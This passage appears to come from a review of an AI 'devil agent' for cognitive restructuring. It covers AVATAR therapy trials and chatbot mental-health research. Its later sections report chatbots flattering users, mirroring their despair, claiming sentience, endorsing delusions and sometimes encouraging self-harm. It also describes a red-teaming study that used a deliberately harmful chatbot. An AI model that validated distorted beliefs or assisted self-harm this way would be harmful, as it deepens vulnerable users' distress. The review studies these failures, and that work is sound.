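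In the first study, 24 people discussed a current problem with three versions of the double: text only, text with the cloned voice, and the full double. Mood and anxiety improved with all three, and the full double generally did best, much as the mirror image did in the comparison of characters. But the procedure made improvement likely, because participants had to immerse themselves in their negative emotions before the first questionnaire and could end the conversation once their distress had eased or the problem had become clearer. Since every version included the double's words, the study can't isolate their effect.

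The second study is more relevant to the dispute. Twelve people, mostly doctoral students under sustained stress, comforted a self-critical double once a week for four weeks. Mood, self-compassion and confidence in handling bad moods rose during sessions, and end-of-session scores tended to increase from week to week. This is better evidence than there is for MIND, because the study covers repeated use and measures self-compassion directly.

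However, the study had no control group, and scores at the start of each session varied without a clear trend. They should have improved from week to week if the sessions had produced lasting change. *CyberSelf* describes the results as preliminary. The questionnaires did not measure how strongly participants believed the criticisms their doubles had voiced.

*A generative AI driven interactive narrative serious game for stress relief* (Hsu, 2026) describes a game whose main character is a gentle therapist who questions players about their own stress. The game awards points when players identify an irrational thought, produce a more balanced one or make a small plan, so it checks for steps that MIND leaves to the story. In a 14-day pilot study with 20 students under moderate to high stress, stress levels fell significantly. As with CACTUS, people seem to have benefited without a devil, although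 the study did not compare the game with a version that had one.

Hsu used GPT-5.2, but the models tested for MIND date from early 2025 or earlier and are now several generations old. A current model would probably make a better guide and strategist but also a more persuasive devil. The old results can't show which change would matter more to a user, so a new version of MIND would need its own tests.

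## What trials of therapist-led versions show

Very few people have tried MIND, but several hundred have tried AVATAR therapy, which Julian Leff invented in Britain in 2008, or later versions of it. The therapy is for people with psychosis, a condition in which a person loses touch with reality in some respects. These patients hear voices that others can't, and the voices often insult or threaten them. In the therapy, the patient sits in front of an animated face and answers its hostile voice, which a therapist controls.

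Hearing a voice is not a cognitive distortion, but the trials can still show whether people get better or worse when they face a realistic copy of something that torments them and a therapist controls that copy.

### How a therapist plays the voice

The patient first designs the avatar on a computer. Garety, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*, describe software that alters the therapist's voice until it sounds like the one the patient hears. The patient also chooses a face, such as a devil, a witch or a robot. The design takes about 20 minutes, and the therapist doesn't press for a perfect likeness because, as a rule of thumb, 70 per cent is a good match.

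The patient also reports exactly what the voice says. In the therapy described by Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues (2018) in *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis*, the therapist sits in a separate room, watches the patient over a video link, and can speak either as the avatar or as themselves. In the first three sessions or so, the avatar repeats the voice's usual phrases, such as "you're worthless", word for word. The therapist, speaking as themselves, then encourages the patient to reply that they won't accept these insults any more.

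From about the fourth session, the therapist has the avatar concede points and acknowledge the patient's good qualities. Patients take home a recording of each dialogue to play when they hear the voice.

In Garety and colleagues' trial, the dialogue with the avatar took up only about 10 minutes of an average 66-minute session. Beforehand, patient and therapist reviewed the week and sometimes rehearsed the difficult moments. Afterwards, they discussed how the dialogue had gone.

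MIND follows the same outline, in that its character starts out despairing and softens as the user replies. But patients in AVATAR therapy learn to stand up to the voice, while MIND's users console it.

### Four trials

Craig and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people in south London to six weekly sessions of AVATAR therapy or the same amount of supportive counselling. The participants had been ill for 20 years on average, and their voices had persisted for at least a year despite treatment. Both groups began at about 30 on a standard interview that scores the severity of voices from 0 to 44. After 12 weeks, the average was 22.8 with AVATAR therapy and 27.5 with counselling. By 24 weeks, the counselling group had improved further, to 25.2, while the AVATAR group had hardly changed, and the remaining gap could easily have been due to chance. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because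 experienced clinicians gave the AVATAR therapy and assistant psychologists gave the counselling.

Garety and colleagues' AVATAR2 trial, with 345 participants at four British sites, compared usual care alone with usual care plus either a brief version of the therapy (six sessions) or an extended one (twelve sessions). The extended version also connected the voice to the patient's life history. The main measure was distress about the voice, scored from 0 to 20, and participants started at almost 16. At 16 weeks, distress was 1.05 points lower with the brief version than with usual care alone, and 1.60 points lower with the extended one. At 28 weeks the differences had shrunk to 0.62 and 1.06, and neither was statistically significant. People who had the extended version heard voices less often at both points than those who had usual care alone. Usual care included no matching extra time with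 a therapist, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention.

In *Immersive virtual reality-assisted therapy targeting persistent auditory verbal hallucinations*, Smith, Vernal and colleagues (2025) report the Danish Challenge trial, which randomly assigned 271 patients to therapy using a virtual-reality headset or to usual treatment plus extra sessions matched in number and length. The headset group had seven weekly sessions and two boosters. Their voices were less severe at 12 weeks, and less frequent at both 12 and 24 weeks, than in the comparison group. At 12 weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in how distressing the voices were or how powerful they seemed.

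*Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy Compared to Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Beaudoin, Potvin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a tougher comparison. In Montreal, 136 people whose schizophrenia had not responded to at least two drugs received nine sessions of either virtual-reality avatar therapy or CBT aimed at voices. The CBT included testing beliefs about the voice against evidence, but nobody played the voice.

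The table shows how much less severe voices were with avatar therapy than with the alternative. Differences are in points on the 44-point scale unless otherwise noted.

| Trial | People | Alternative | End of treatment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craig and colleagues | 150 | Supportive counselling | 3.8 | 1.6, not significant |
| Garety and colleagues, brief version | 231 | Usual care | 2.0 | 1.6, not significant |
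| Garety and colleagues, extended version | 229 | Usual care | 2.3 | 1.9, not significant |
| Smith and colleagues | 271 | Usual care with matched extra sessions | 2.3 | Not significant |
| Beaudoin and colleagues | 136 | CBT | No significant difference | 0.61 standard deviations |

(The two rows for AVATAR2 share the same 115 people in usual care.)

In the first three trials, avatar therapy did better than the comparison groups at the end of treatment but was not clearly ahead some months later. In the Montreal trial, the avatar and CBT groups did not differ at the end of treatment, but the avatar group was moderately ahead three months later because it kept improving while the CBT group lost some of its early gains. Another trial against CBT is needed to show whether that pattern is reliable. NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, has recommended AVATAR therapy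 for use while researchers gather more evidence.

These are respectable results for people who still heard voices after years of medication. They are much weaker evidence that the avatar itself caused the improvement, since patients who had ordinary counselling nearly caught up with those who had talked to an avatar.

### Whether patients came to believe the voice

Critics of MIND worry about belief more than mood, and these trials measured some beliefs. One questionnaire measured how all-powerful the voice seemed to patients. Craig and colleagues found that AVATAR therapy reduced this belief more than counselling did at 12 weeks, but not at 24. In AVATAR2, the extended version reduced it at 28 weeks, while the brief version did not reduce it at any assessment. Neither trial changed how malevolent the voice seemed. Patients who had the extended version also became less distressed by their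 persecutory beliefs and less sure of them, and that improvement was still present at 28 weeks.

*The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life* adds reports from 200 AVATAR2 participants, made on their phones during ordinary days. After either version of the therapy, patients rated the voice as less powerful at moments when it was silent but on their minds. Critics worry about a similar situation, in which a person goes home and keeps thinking about what they heard, but here the therapy seems to have reduced the voice's power. Patients had practised answering the voice assertively but didn't report doing so more in daily life, so the practice may not work in the way its designers expect. Participants completed only about 40 per cent of the questionnaires, which makes both findings less certain.

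A patient could decide that a voice is powerless and still agree with it that they are worthless. The trials' closest measure of that agreement was self-esteem. Craig and colleagues found no difference in self-esteem between AVATAR therapy and counselling. In the Montreal trial, self-esteem improved after avatar therapy, but not significantly more than after CBT. So patients who heard the insults again from the avatar did not, on average, end up thinking less of themselves than patients in the comparison treatments.

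### People who got worse

Some people can get worse even when the average improves. In Craig and colleagues' trial, five people in the AVATAR group and seven in the counselling group were admitted to hospital during the 24 weeks. An independent committee attributed none of the adverse events to either therapy.

AVATAR2 is harder to interpret because there were 30 serious adverse events with the extended version, compared with 14 each with the brief version and usual care. Two people in the extended group died, one by suicide. Independent reviewers concluded that neither death was related to the therapy, but rated six other events, five of them in the extended group, as "possibly related", mainly because they happened close to a course of therapy. All but one of the six were hospital admissions. Garety and colleagues point out that therapists who see patients for twice as many sessions hear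 about more of their troubles, which probably explains part of the excess. Psychiatric admissions were almost equal across the three groups. But the extended version also dealt with traumatic memories, and the researchers think this may have caused some of the milder, temporary rises in distress.

The clearest warning comes from a Danish trial, in which Smith and colleagues report six serious events that the therapy might have caused among the 140 people assigned to it. Five were hospital admissions because the voices had got worse, and one was an episode of self-harm. People with schizophrenia also go into hospital without avatar therapy, so six in 140 is not a rate of harm. Still, clinicians who believed in the therapy thought it could plausibly have made a few patients seriously worse.

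Beaudoin and colleagues asked patients about unwanted effects. Of the 50 people in each group who answered, 31 attributed at least one to their treatment. Half of the avatar group reported unwanted symptoms, compared with about a third of the CBT group, a difference that could be due to chance. Two people in the avatar group had psychiatric admissions, compared with six in the CBT group. But the researchers excluded patients who became too unstable to continue and could not get follow-up data from them, so anyone badly upset by either therapy was probably missing from the results.

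Dropout can hide harm in the same way, because a patient who can't stand the avatar may stop coming. In Craig and colleagues' trial, 27 people stopped partway and 20 never attended, though only five of those 20 were in the AVATAR group. About three-quarters of each Montreal group completed all nine sessions. In AVATAR2, 82 per cent completed the brief version and 58 per cent the extended one. Patients counted as completing the brief version after only four of six sessions, compared with ten of twelve for the extended one, but Garety and colleagues also suspect that the work on trauma put people off.

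Christensen, Rydborg and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight Danish therapists and ten patients for *Immersive Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy for Distressing Voices in Psychosis*. The therapists named the therapy's intensity as the main reason people left. One patient had preferred to adjust their medication.

Knowing in advance who will do badly would help. Garety and colleagues checked whether age, background or the character of the voice affected how much people benefited, but found no effect they considered reliable.

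### Frightening sessions

Most of the patients Christensen and colleagues interviewed found their first meeting with the avatar frightening. Some cried, panicked or felt sick. "I was shaking. I collapsed in the chair," one said. The same patient used to go to bed hoping not to wake up, but after the therapy looked forward to the next day.

Another patient's voice was indifferent to the therapy at first, then became so threatening that the patient went into hospital. The patient later returned, finished the course, and said the voice had lost power as the fear of it faded. Both patients would have been recorded as harmed on a questionnaire given halfway through.

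These accounts can't show how often a terrible session leads to a good result, because everyone interviewed had completed six or seven sessions. Patients who panicked and dropped out might have described their experience differently.

Some evidence comes from larger groups. Rus-Calafell, Ward and colleagues (2020) tracked patients' anxiety across sessions in *The Role of Sense of Voice Presence and Anxiety Reduction*. Anxiety during the dialogues fell, especially after the first three sessions, according to a later case study, *Using Virtual Reality Social Environments to Promote Outcomes' Generalization of AVATAR Therapy*. Christensen and colleagues add that good outcomes seemed to depend on both falling anxiety and a strong feeling that the voice was really there.

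Patients may have become less anxious by the third session because they had got used to the voice and learned to face its abuse, as people do in exposure therapy. But the therapist also starts to make the avatar kinder at roughly that point, so patients may have become less anxious because the abuse had stopped. The difference matters for MIND, whose English prompts require the character to improve in every round. If the avatar's kindness brings most of the relief, a devil that reliably softens might calm users without teaching them much.

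The feeling that the encounter is real also appears less dangerous than critics of close copies might expect. *The Relationship between Sense of Presence, Emotional Response, and Clinical Outcomes* reports that patients who felt it more strongly had a larger reduction in voices. They also felt more in control and more serene, without feeling more negative emotion. The study was exploratory and correlational, so the result may only mean that people who are doing well become absorbed more easily. It also leaves open whether a very frightening session makes later harm more likely.

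### When the voice is the patient's own

Some therapies deal with self-criticism, which is much closer to what the devil says. In two-chair work, any improvement would support practising an answer to criticism. It would be little evidence that hearing new criticisms from somebody else is safe, because the patient supplies the critic's words.

The virtual-reality exercises that inspired MIND have no hostile speaker. In one of them, people with depression comforted an avatar of themselves as a child, then changed places with it and heard their own words. Their depression had eased a month later. Everyone went through both halves, so the result can't show whether changing places added anything. If the benefit comes from hearing one's own kind words, MIND's users miss the most useful part.

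Beaudoin and colleagues mention patients in AVATAR therapy who came to see the voice as part of themselves and changed the avatar until it represented them. Therapists in Montreal have also begun to use avatars with depressed patients, some of which voice the patient's self-criticism. This is the closest therapist-led equivalent to an agent that voices a user's distortions, but it has not yet been tested in a randomised trial.

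### From a therapist to a program

The first difficulty in applying these trials to MIND is that they involve a different kind of voice. Most of Craig and colleagues' patients thought a person was speaking to them, and about a third thought they knew who it was, so they could treat the voice as an opponent. A student who thinks "I'm useless" usually takes this as her own opinion, and has to be persuaded that there is anything to oppose. MIND may help by giving the thought to another character, but the AVATAR therapy trials aren't evidence that this works, because their patients already heard the voice as somebody else.

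An AVATAR therapist repeats what the patient hears every day, so the avatar's early attacks contain little that is new. The language-model agent generates its own lines and may introduce a fear the user never had. The trials therefore offer some reassurance that repeating familiar insults is safe, but very little that introducing new ones is.

A therapist can also adjust the intensity second by second. In Montreal, the therapist watched through a one-way mirror and could pause, make the avatar disappear and speak to the patient directly. Danish patients had a panic button that removed the avatar, and staff changed the pace or length of the encounters for 29 per cent of them because of anxiety. In *Patient perspectives on modified virtual reality-assisted therapy for persistent auditory verbal hallucinations*, Rasmussen, Vernal and colleagues (2026) asked 15 patients about versions with more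 expressive avatars or more recognisable settings. Most changes seemed to make the therapy more effective, but the researchers recommend introducing realistic settings gradually.

MIND can't make such adjustments because it can't detect that a user is shaking. But a few lines of text are probably much less frightening than a face that stares and insults, and a user can close the window, so a program may need less control than a headset does. This is a reasonable guess, but the avatar trials can't confirm it because they all used a face and a voice.

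Even a skilled therapist can't make the voice a patient hears change along with the avatar. One Danish patient found it confusing that the avatar agreed to be kinder while the real voice said it didn't want to. Something similar could happen to a MIND user whose character becomes more cheerful as designed while their own thoughts stay as bleak as before.

Preparation and debriefing took up most of each session, and none of the four trials tested the therapy without them. The AVATAR2 therapists had on average more than 11 years' experience of psychological treatment and usually had weekly supervision. Results differed only slightly from one therapist to another, which shows that trained therapists are fairly interchangeable but doesn't show that patients could do without one. One Danish patient thought it would have been really difficult to handle the anxiety alone. Another found it strange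 but reassuring that the person attacking her as the avatar was also "one of my biggest supporters". MIND's guide gives advice, but it has no relationship with the user before the scene and doesn't talk with them afterwards.

The recordings are the part of AVATAR therapy that patients use without a therapist. Garety and colleagues found that some patients listened to them more than others, and thought this part of the therapy needed improvement. They don't report harm from the recordings. But by the time patients listen, they have already answered the voice with a therapist's help, and the recording includes their answer.

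The trial patients were far more ill than the eight students in MIND's experiment, so it is encouraging that most of them tolerated the avatar. But they were also under the care of psychiatric teams, nearly all took medication, and the trials excluded people in acute crisis. A depressed person alone at night may be less ill but in more danger, because nobody would notice if the session went wrong.

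Only a fairly narrow finding therefore carries over to software. Hearing a cruel sentence again from a convincing speaker does not seem to strengthen its hold on most people, provided that they are prepared for it and somebody helps them answer. This is evidence against the idea that voicing a distressing thought is harmful in itself. The trials do not rule out that a minority will get worse, and the Danish hospital admissions make this more credible. Supporters of MIND also can't assume that it would help as much, because the measured benefit came from a course of therapy in which the avatar spoke for a few minutes a week.

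Garety and colleagues wrote in 2024 that work would soon begin on AI agents that could conduct the avatar dialogues, partly so that patients could practise between sessions. If such agents are built, researchers could test more directly how much the therapy's effect depends on a person voicing the avatar. They could give some patients an AI avatar and others one voiced by a therapist, with the same preparation and debriefing.

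## Whether chatbots weaken or strengthen distorted thinking

In AVATAR therapy, the person who voices the insults also helps the patient answer them. MIND splits this work between two language-model agents: a devil that voices the distorted thought and a guide that is meant to lead the user out of it. The guide works much like an ordinary mental-health chatbot, and researchers have studied such chatbots far more than devil agents.

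### Chatbots that help people restructure thoughts

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot with US adults who had depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms fell significantly more among those who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. This is better evidence than anything published on MIND, but people on a waiting list get no attention, so the trial can't show that cognitive restructuring caused the improvement. Symptom scores also don't measure whether anyone stopped believing a particular thought.

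Other trials have the same gap. *Crisp* (2025) randomly assigned 90 volunteers to a chatbot built for cognitive restructuring, GPT-4o or a commercial support chatbot, and measured their mood with PANAS before and after the conversation. It had no chatbot-free control group, and PANAS covers only current mood. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) had a stronger design. Afghan women spent an hour with either GPT-4 or a chatbot acting as a supportive listener, or joined a waiting list. They repeated a questionnaire on anxiety and depression a week later. A week is long enough to find out whether relief lasts, but the questionnaire doesn't cover individual beliefs.

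Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, examined conversations with CRBot, a program that used GPT-4 to help users find a distorted thought, weigh the evidence and replace the thought. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23, none of them severely distressed, had a total of 95 conversations with it. Four mental-health professionals who had not helped to design CRBot then read the logs. They agreed that it followed the steps of cognitive restructuring, and one said its questions resembled their own.

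They also found mistakes:

- CRBot replied "That's a great example!" to a user who had hardly given one.
- It took "maybe" to mean yes, when people who say "maybe" in therapy are often closer to no.
- It ended a question with "right?", which an anxious person may agree with just to please.
- It tried to correct anger that one reviewer thought was a healthy reaction to another person's behaviour.
- It carried on with the exercise when a user's short replies suggested that they had lost interest.

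The praise for a weak answer matters especially for MIND, because its character may cheer up no matter what the user writes. In both programs, a user could finish the exercise without finding a convincing reply. CRBot also wrote about 2.6 words for every word a user wrote, which is a lot for a technique that depends on people working out the answer themselves. A model newer than GPT-4 may avoid many of these mistakes.

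Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental-health conditions who had used language models for support. The participants found the models helpful for seeing everyday worries and intrusive thoughts differently, but inadequate for trauma, suicidal thoughts and complicated social problems. They based these limits partly on their own experience of therapy, so someone who has never had therapy might not know when to stop relying on a chatbot.

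### Agreement without challenge

Language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot after users complained of excessive validation. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe this episode in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, which also reports their study of 18 people in the US who used general chatbots for emotional support. The participants valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged. But they also said the chatbots confirmed only their side of a story, and some kept using them despite knowing about this problem.

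Vecchione and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, especially when users revealed that they were vulnerable. This could be a problem for MIND, because a guide that sounds sympathetic may be less likely to disagree with the thought it is supposed to challenge.

Drawing on earlier work, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, distinguish sycophancy that praises the user from sycophancy that more quietly mirrors the user's outlook. If a user thinks "I'm useless", praise contradicts the thought, even if badly. A chatbot that mirrors the user might instead reply that anyone would feel like a failure after a year like that, which is kind but leaves the thought unchallenged.

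Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, found this kind of reply in a red-teaming study, in which researchers deliberately look for a system's failures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated 15 patients with alcohol problems, who talked to two versions of ChatGPT, a version of Gemini and a popular "Psychologist" character on Character.ai. For comparison, the simulated patients also talked to a deliberately harmful chatbot and read a self-help booklet. The study covered 369 sessions. After each exchange, the program simulating the patient updated 1-to-5 scores for the patient's hopelessness and the strength of beliefs such as "I am a failure".

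Clinicians and trainees who read some of the transcripts noticed conversations in which the chatbot echoed the patient's despair when it should have changed direction. In one, the simulated patient's private reasoning was "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness." This is co-rumination with a chatbot instead of a sympathetic friend. Of these findings, it is the closest to the concern about MIND, because the belief is an ordinary gloomy one.

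However, a language model wrote the patient's side of the conversation, so no real person became more hopeless. The clinicians and trainees rated the simulated patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5 on average. Steenstra and colleagues also compared each simulated patient's scores with its answers to standard questionnaires. The correlation was 0.97 for hopelessness but only 0.61 for negative core beliefs, the lowest of the ten states they tracked. The simulation therefore seems to measure belief least reliably, though the tests of MIND did not measure it at all.

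### Delusions are a different problem

Most research on chatbots that strengthen beliefs is about delusions, which the standard American psychiatric manual defines as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". A student with a cognitive distortion, such as thinking she is useless after failing an exam, may reconsider when a friend mentions her good marks, but a man who is certain that the world is a computer simulation he can edit will probably explain away whatever a friend says.

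The boundary between distorted thinking and delusion is not sharp. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, point out that mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and that clinicians worry when a person becomes more convinced, preoccupied and distressed. A distorted thought can also become more convincing, preoccupying and distressing.

Journalists often use the term "AI psychosis" for delusions that appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the term isn't a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has established that chatbots cause these delusions. According to Nicholls and colleagues, most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of psychotic illness.

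These delusions also tend to be flattering. In many of them, the user believes they have made a great scientific discovery or awakened a conscious machine, so a chatbot's praise directly reinforces the belief. The devil agent's speeches are disparaging, so we can't use the rate at which chatbots encourage delusions to estimate how often MIND would convince someone that they are a failure. But the way a conversation builds on itself could be similar in both cases.

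### How a conversation builds on itself

Suppose someone is talking to an ordinary chatbot about their friends. The feedback loop would go like this:

1. The user states a belief: "They only invite me because they feel sorry for me."
2. The model agrees and elaborates. It suggests that this may be why the friends were so quiet last time.
3. The suggestion becomes part of the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes its next reply.
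4. The user remembers another quiet evening that seems to fit.
5. The model's next reply builds on both evenings and on its own earlier guess, which by now looks like an established fact.

Nicholls and colleagues explain that a model adapts to patterns in its context, and that the effect can grow as more of the context fits the same pattern. The first version of ChatGPT could process only about the last 3,000 words of a conversation, so it soon lost access to earlier remarks. Some newer models can process hundreds of times as much, and some also keep details between conversations, so an idea can now build up over weeks.

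Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in conversation logs donated by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their families. Where the researchers could identify the model, most conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They used a newer model to label each message for 28 features, and its labels matched those of human judges on 78 per cent of a sample.

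About 15 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 per cent of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 per cent. Moore and colleagues give the overall share of sycophantic messages as more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent.

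The researchers recruited people who felt harmed and left out logs with no sign of delusions, so these figures can't show how often chatbots have this effect. The study also can't show whether the same people would have become delusional without a chatbot.

Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. They analysed 390,447 messages, also from 19 people and apparently from nearly the same collection, so the two studies are not independent evidence. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect then fades. For each pathway of influence, such as from chatbot to user, the boost at any moment is

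boost = β × z

Here z is the remaining influence of all earlier delusional messages on that pathway. It rises with each new one and is multiplied by e^(−λ) at every turn, so its half-life is ln 2 / λ turns. β converts z into log-odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average boost (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
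| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot's own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect had almost disappeared a few turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average effect, a log-odds increase of 1.09, which roughly triples the odds of a delusional message. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after it is pushed.

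A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users explained the data much less well. This supports the idea of a loop but doesn't prove it, because something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness or several sleepless nights, could make delusional messages from both sides more frequent. The labels also don't measure how firmly people believed what they wrote.

This self-reinforcing pattern can also help the user. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models in simulated 12-turn conversations and describes one in which the model refused to be the user's soulmate and recommended professional help. Once a model had intervened in this way, it usually continued to do so. If MIND's guide clearly challenges a distorted thought in the first round, its summary may help later rounds do the same.

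### Newer models and longer conversations

GPT-4o is an old model, and some newer ones do much better. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the same collection of logs, covering 18 of the users, and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. The users' messages were real, but no user read the new replies. Another language model judged whether each reply showed a harmful behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The table gives the results for the delusion-related behaviours.

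| Source of the replies (tested in 2026) | Delusion-related behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The original figure is so high because the researchers picked excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o, the model behind most of those conversations, did better when retested. The fair comparison for GPT-5.4 is therefore GPT-4o's 50.3 per cent, which is still more than three times GPT-5.4's rate. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or claimed a bond with the user in 27 per cent of replies, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

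Longer conversation histories made several behaviours worse. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the model failed to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. Short tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) adds that every reply in a conversation may seem harmless on its own while the whole conversation shows a person getting worse.

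Nicholls and colleagues found that a long conversation history doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually became convinced that reality was a simulation. Five models were given 0, 50 or 116 turns of this conversation and then answered new messages from Lee, and human raters scored the answers. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier and tended to get worse with more history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer and intervened more firmly as the history grew. They often used the relationship with Lee to do so, for example by taking responsibility for earlier replies that had encouraged him.

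In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this test with 42 simulated users in place of the human actor. GPT-4o was again the riskiest of three models and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies used imitations of vulnerable people. Researchers also usually test models through the interface for software developers, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that tests almost never use the apps in which people have these conversations.

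Companies have since replaced all these models, and nobody seems to have published comparable tests of their successors. MIND's main model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is older than any of the Gemini models here. A newer model might make a safer guide, but neither size nor release date reliably predicts how a model will behave.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and Varadarajan (2026) ran pairs of simulated conversations with six models. In each pair, one user was distressed and delusional, and the other was only distressed. The models recognised distress about equally often in both, but they made safety interventions up to 4.5 times less often when the user was delusional. The failures were linked to how much of the user's story the model had accepted, not to how much sympathy it had shown.

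If this also holds for ordinary distortions, MIND's guide can safely say that failing an exam is miserable, but treating "I'll never pass anything" as a fact would be risky. Aquilina and colleagues also found that telling a model to assess the user's distress made matters worse in the delusional conversations. Explicit instructions on how to respond to a delusion helped, but the model first had to recognise the delusion, and the models that most needed improvement did this unreliably.

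### When the character is meant to be distorted

MIND's devil agent is designed to voice distorted thoughts about itself, such as that it will never amount to anything. An ordinary chatbot that said this about a user would be malfunctioning. Counting distorted sentences, as one might for an ordinary chatbot, would therefore show little about MIND's safety. The distortion becomes dangerous if it continues after the exercise, affects the guide's advice, or sounds to the user like the program's own opinion.

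Mehta and colleagues give some reason to worry that distorted thinking could outlast the exercise. Some of the delusional conversations they studied seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turn into real belief. These conversations involved real users, but they were open-ended and had no guide. The published MIND sessions lasted only four or five rounds, which leaves much less time for an idea to build up. Using MIND every night about the same worry would allow more time, even if the program started afresh each session, because the user would still remember the earlier speeches.

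The guide could accept a distorted thought as true because it reads the devil's thoughts before it gives advice. Some of the models that Nicholls and colleagues tested accepted the user's delusion while trying to keep the user safe. The guide would make a similar mistake if it suggested careers for people who are no good at anything without asking whether that was true of the character. In the exam-failure case, the guide avoided this by suggesting a question about the evidence before one about life without a diploma.

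MIND's separate agents may give it some protection here. In Mehta and colleagues' analysis, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. MIND's guide has its own prompt, in which the despairing speech belongs to another character, so the guide's replies don't have to be consistent with it. When someone asks a general chatbot to play their inner critic and then give advice, both parts are in the same conversation, and the model may repeat the critic's claims in its advice. This suggests that using a general chatbot this way is riskier than using MIND, but no study has compared them.

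Users may also take the devil's speech as the program's opinion of them, since they have just told the program what worries them. The harmful chatbot in Steenstra and colleagues' study told its simulated patients that they were selfish and would never change, and all of them dropped out after the first session. The devil instead says "I'm useless", which gives users much less reason to leave, and they may well stay because they feel sorry for the character.

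Sycophancy could then help or harm, depending on what the user writes. A model that tends to agree will concede when the user defends the character, and may do so too easily. It could also agree with a tired user who writes "you're right, there's no point". None of the published tests of MIND examined what happens when the user agrees with the devil. Researchers could test this without putting anyone at risk by giving the guide a series of despairing speeches and replies that agree with them, and counting how often it still questions the thought after ten or twenty rounds.

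## Supervised use, screening and stopping rules

Until someone runs that test, a developer could still offer a devil agent to selected users under professional supervision. Chen and colleagues consider supervision by licensed professionals essential before anyone deploys MIND, which they don't intend to replace treatment. They don't explain what the professionals would do.

### What a supervisor adds

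After two months with a client, a therapist probably has information that is unavailable to MIND, such as whether the firm really is closing the branch and whether "useless" is the client's own word or a parent's.

Timing is another reason for supervision. One counsellor told Shirvani and colleagues that many people need counselling to "disturb" them before they can change. But pushing someone too hard or too soon can do harm, and the professionals they interviewed doubted that AI had the judgement to avoid it. One also feared that users who went deep into their thoughts with a self-clone might be more likely to harm themselves if no real person was there to restrain it.

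Supervision could mean choosing and preparing clients, sitting with them during the conversations and stepping in, or reading the transcripts afterwards. Shirvani and colleagues suggest that reading transcripts may keep people safe in less intensive uses, but may not be enough to make the conversations effective.

One objection to requiring a therapist is that it brings back much of the expense MIND was meant to avoid, though how much depends on the kind of supervision. If a therapist takes five minutes to read a transcript, they could check twelve sessions in the hour it takes to see one client. But a therapist who reads a transcript on Monday can't help someone who got worse on Saturday night. Live supervision could help, but it would cost about as much as therapy.

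Supervision also reduces privacy. One participant in Shirvani's experiment was sometimes more honest with the chatbot than with their therapist. They might have held back if they had known their therapist would read the conversation.

These drawbacks are serious, but people without a therapist would lose little by using an ordinary CBT chatbot instead. In MIND's student experiment, students who used such a chatbot improved nearly as much as those who used MIND. Cheap access to a devil agent is worth defending only if the agent itself adds a benefit, which nobody has shown.

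### Choosing the users

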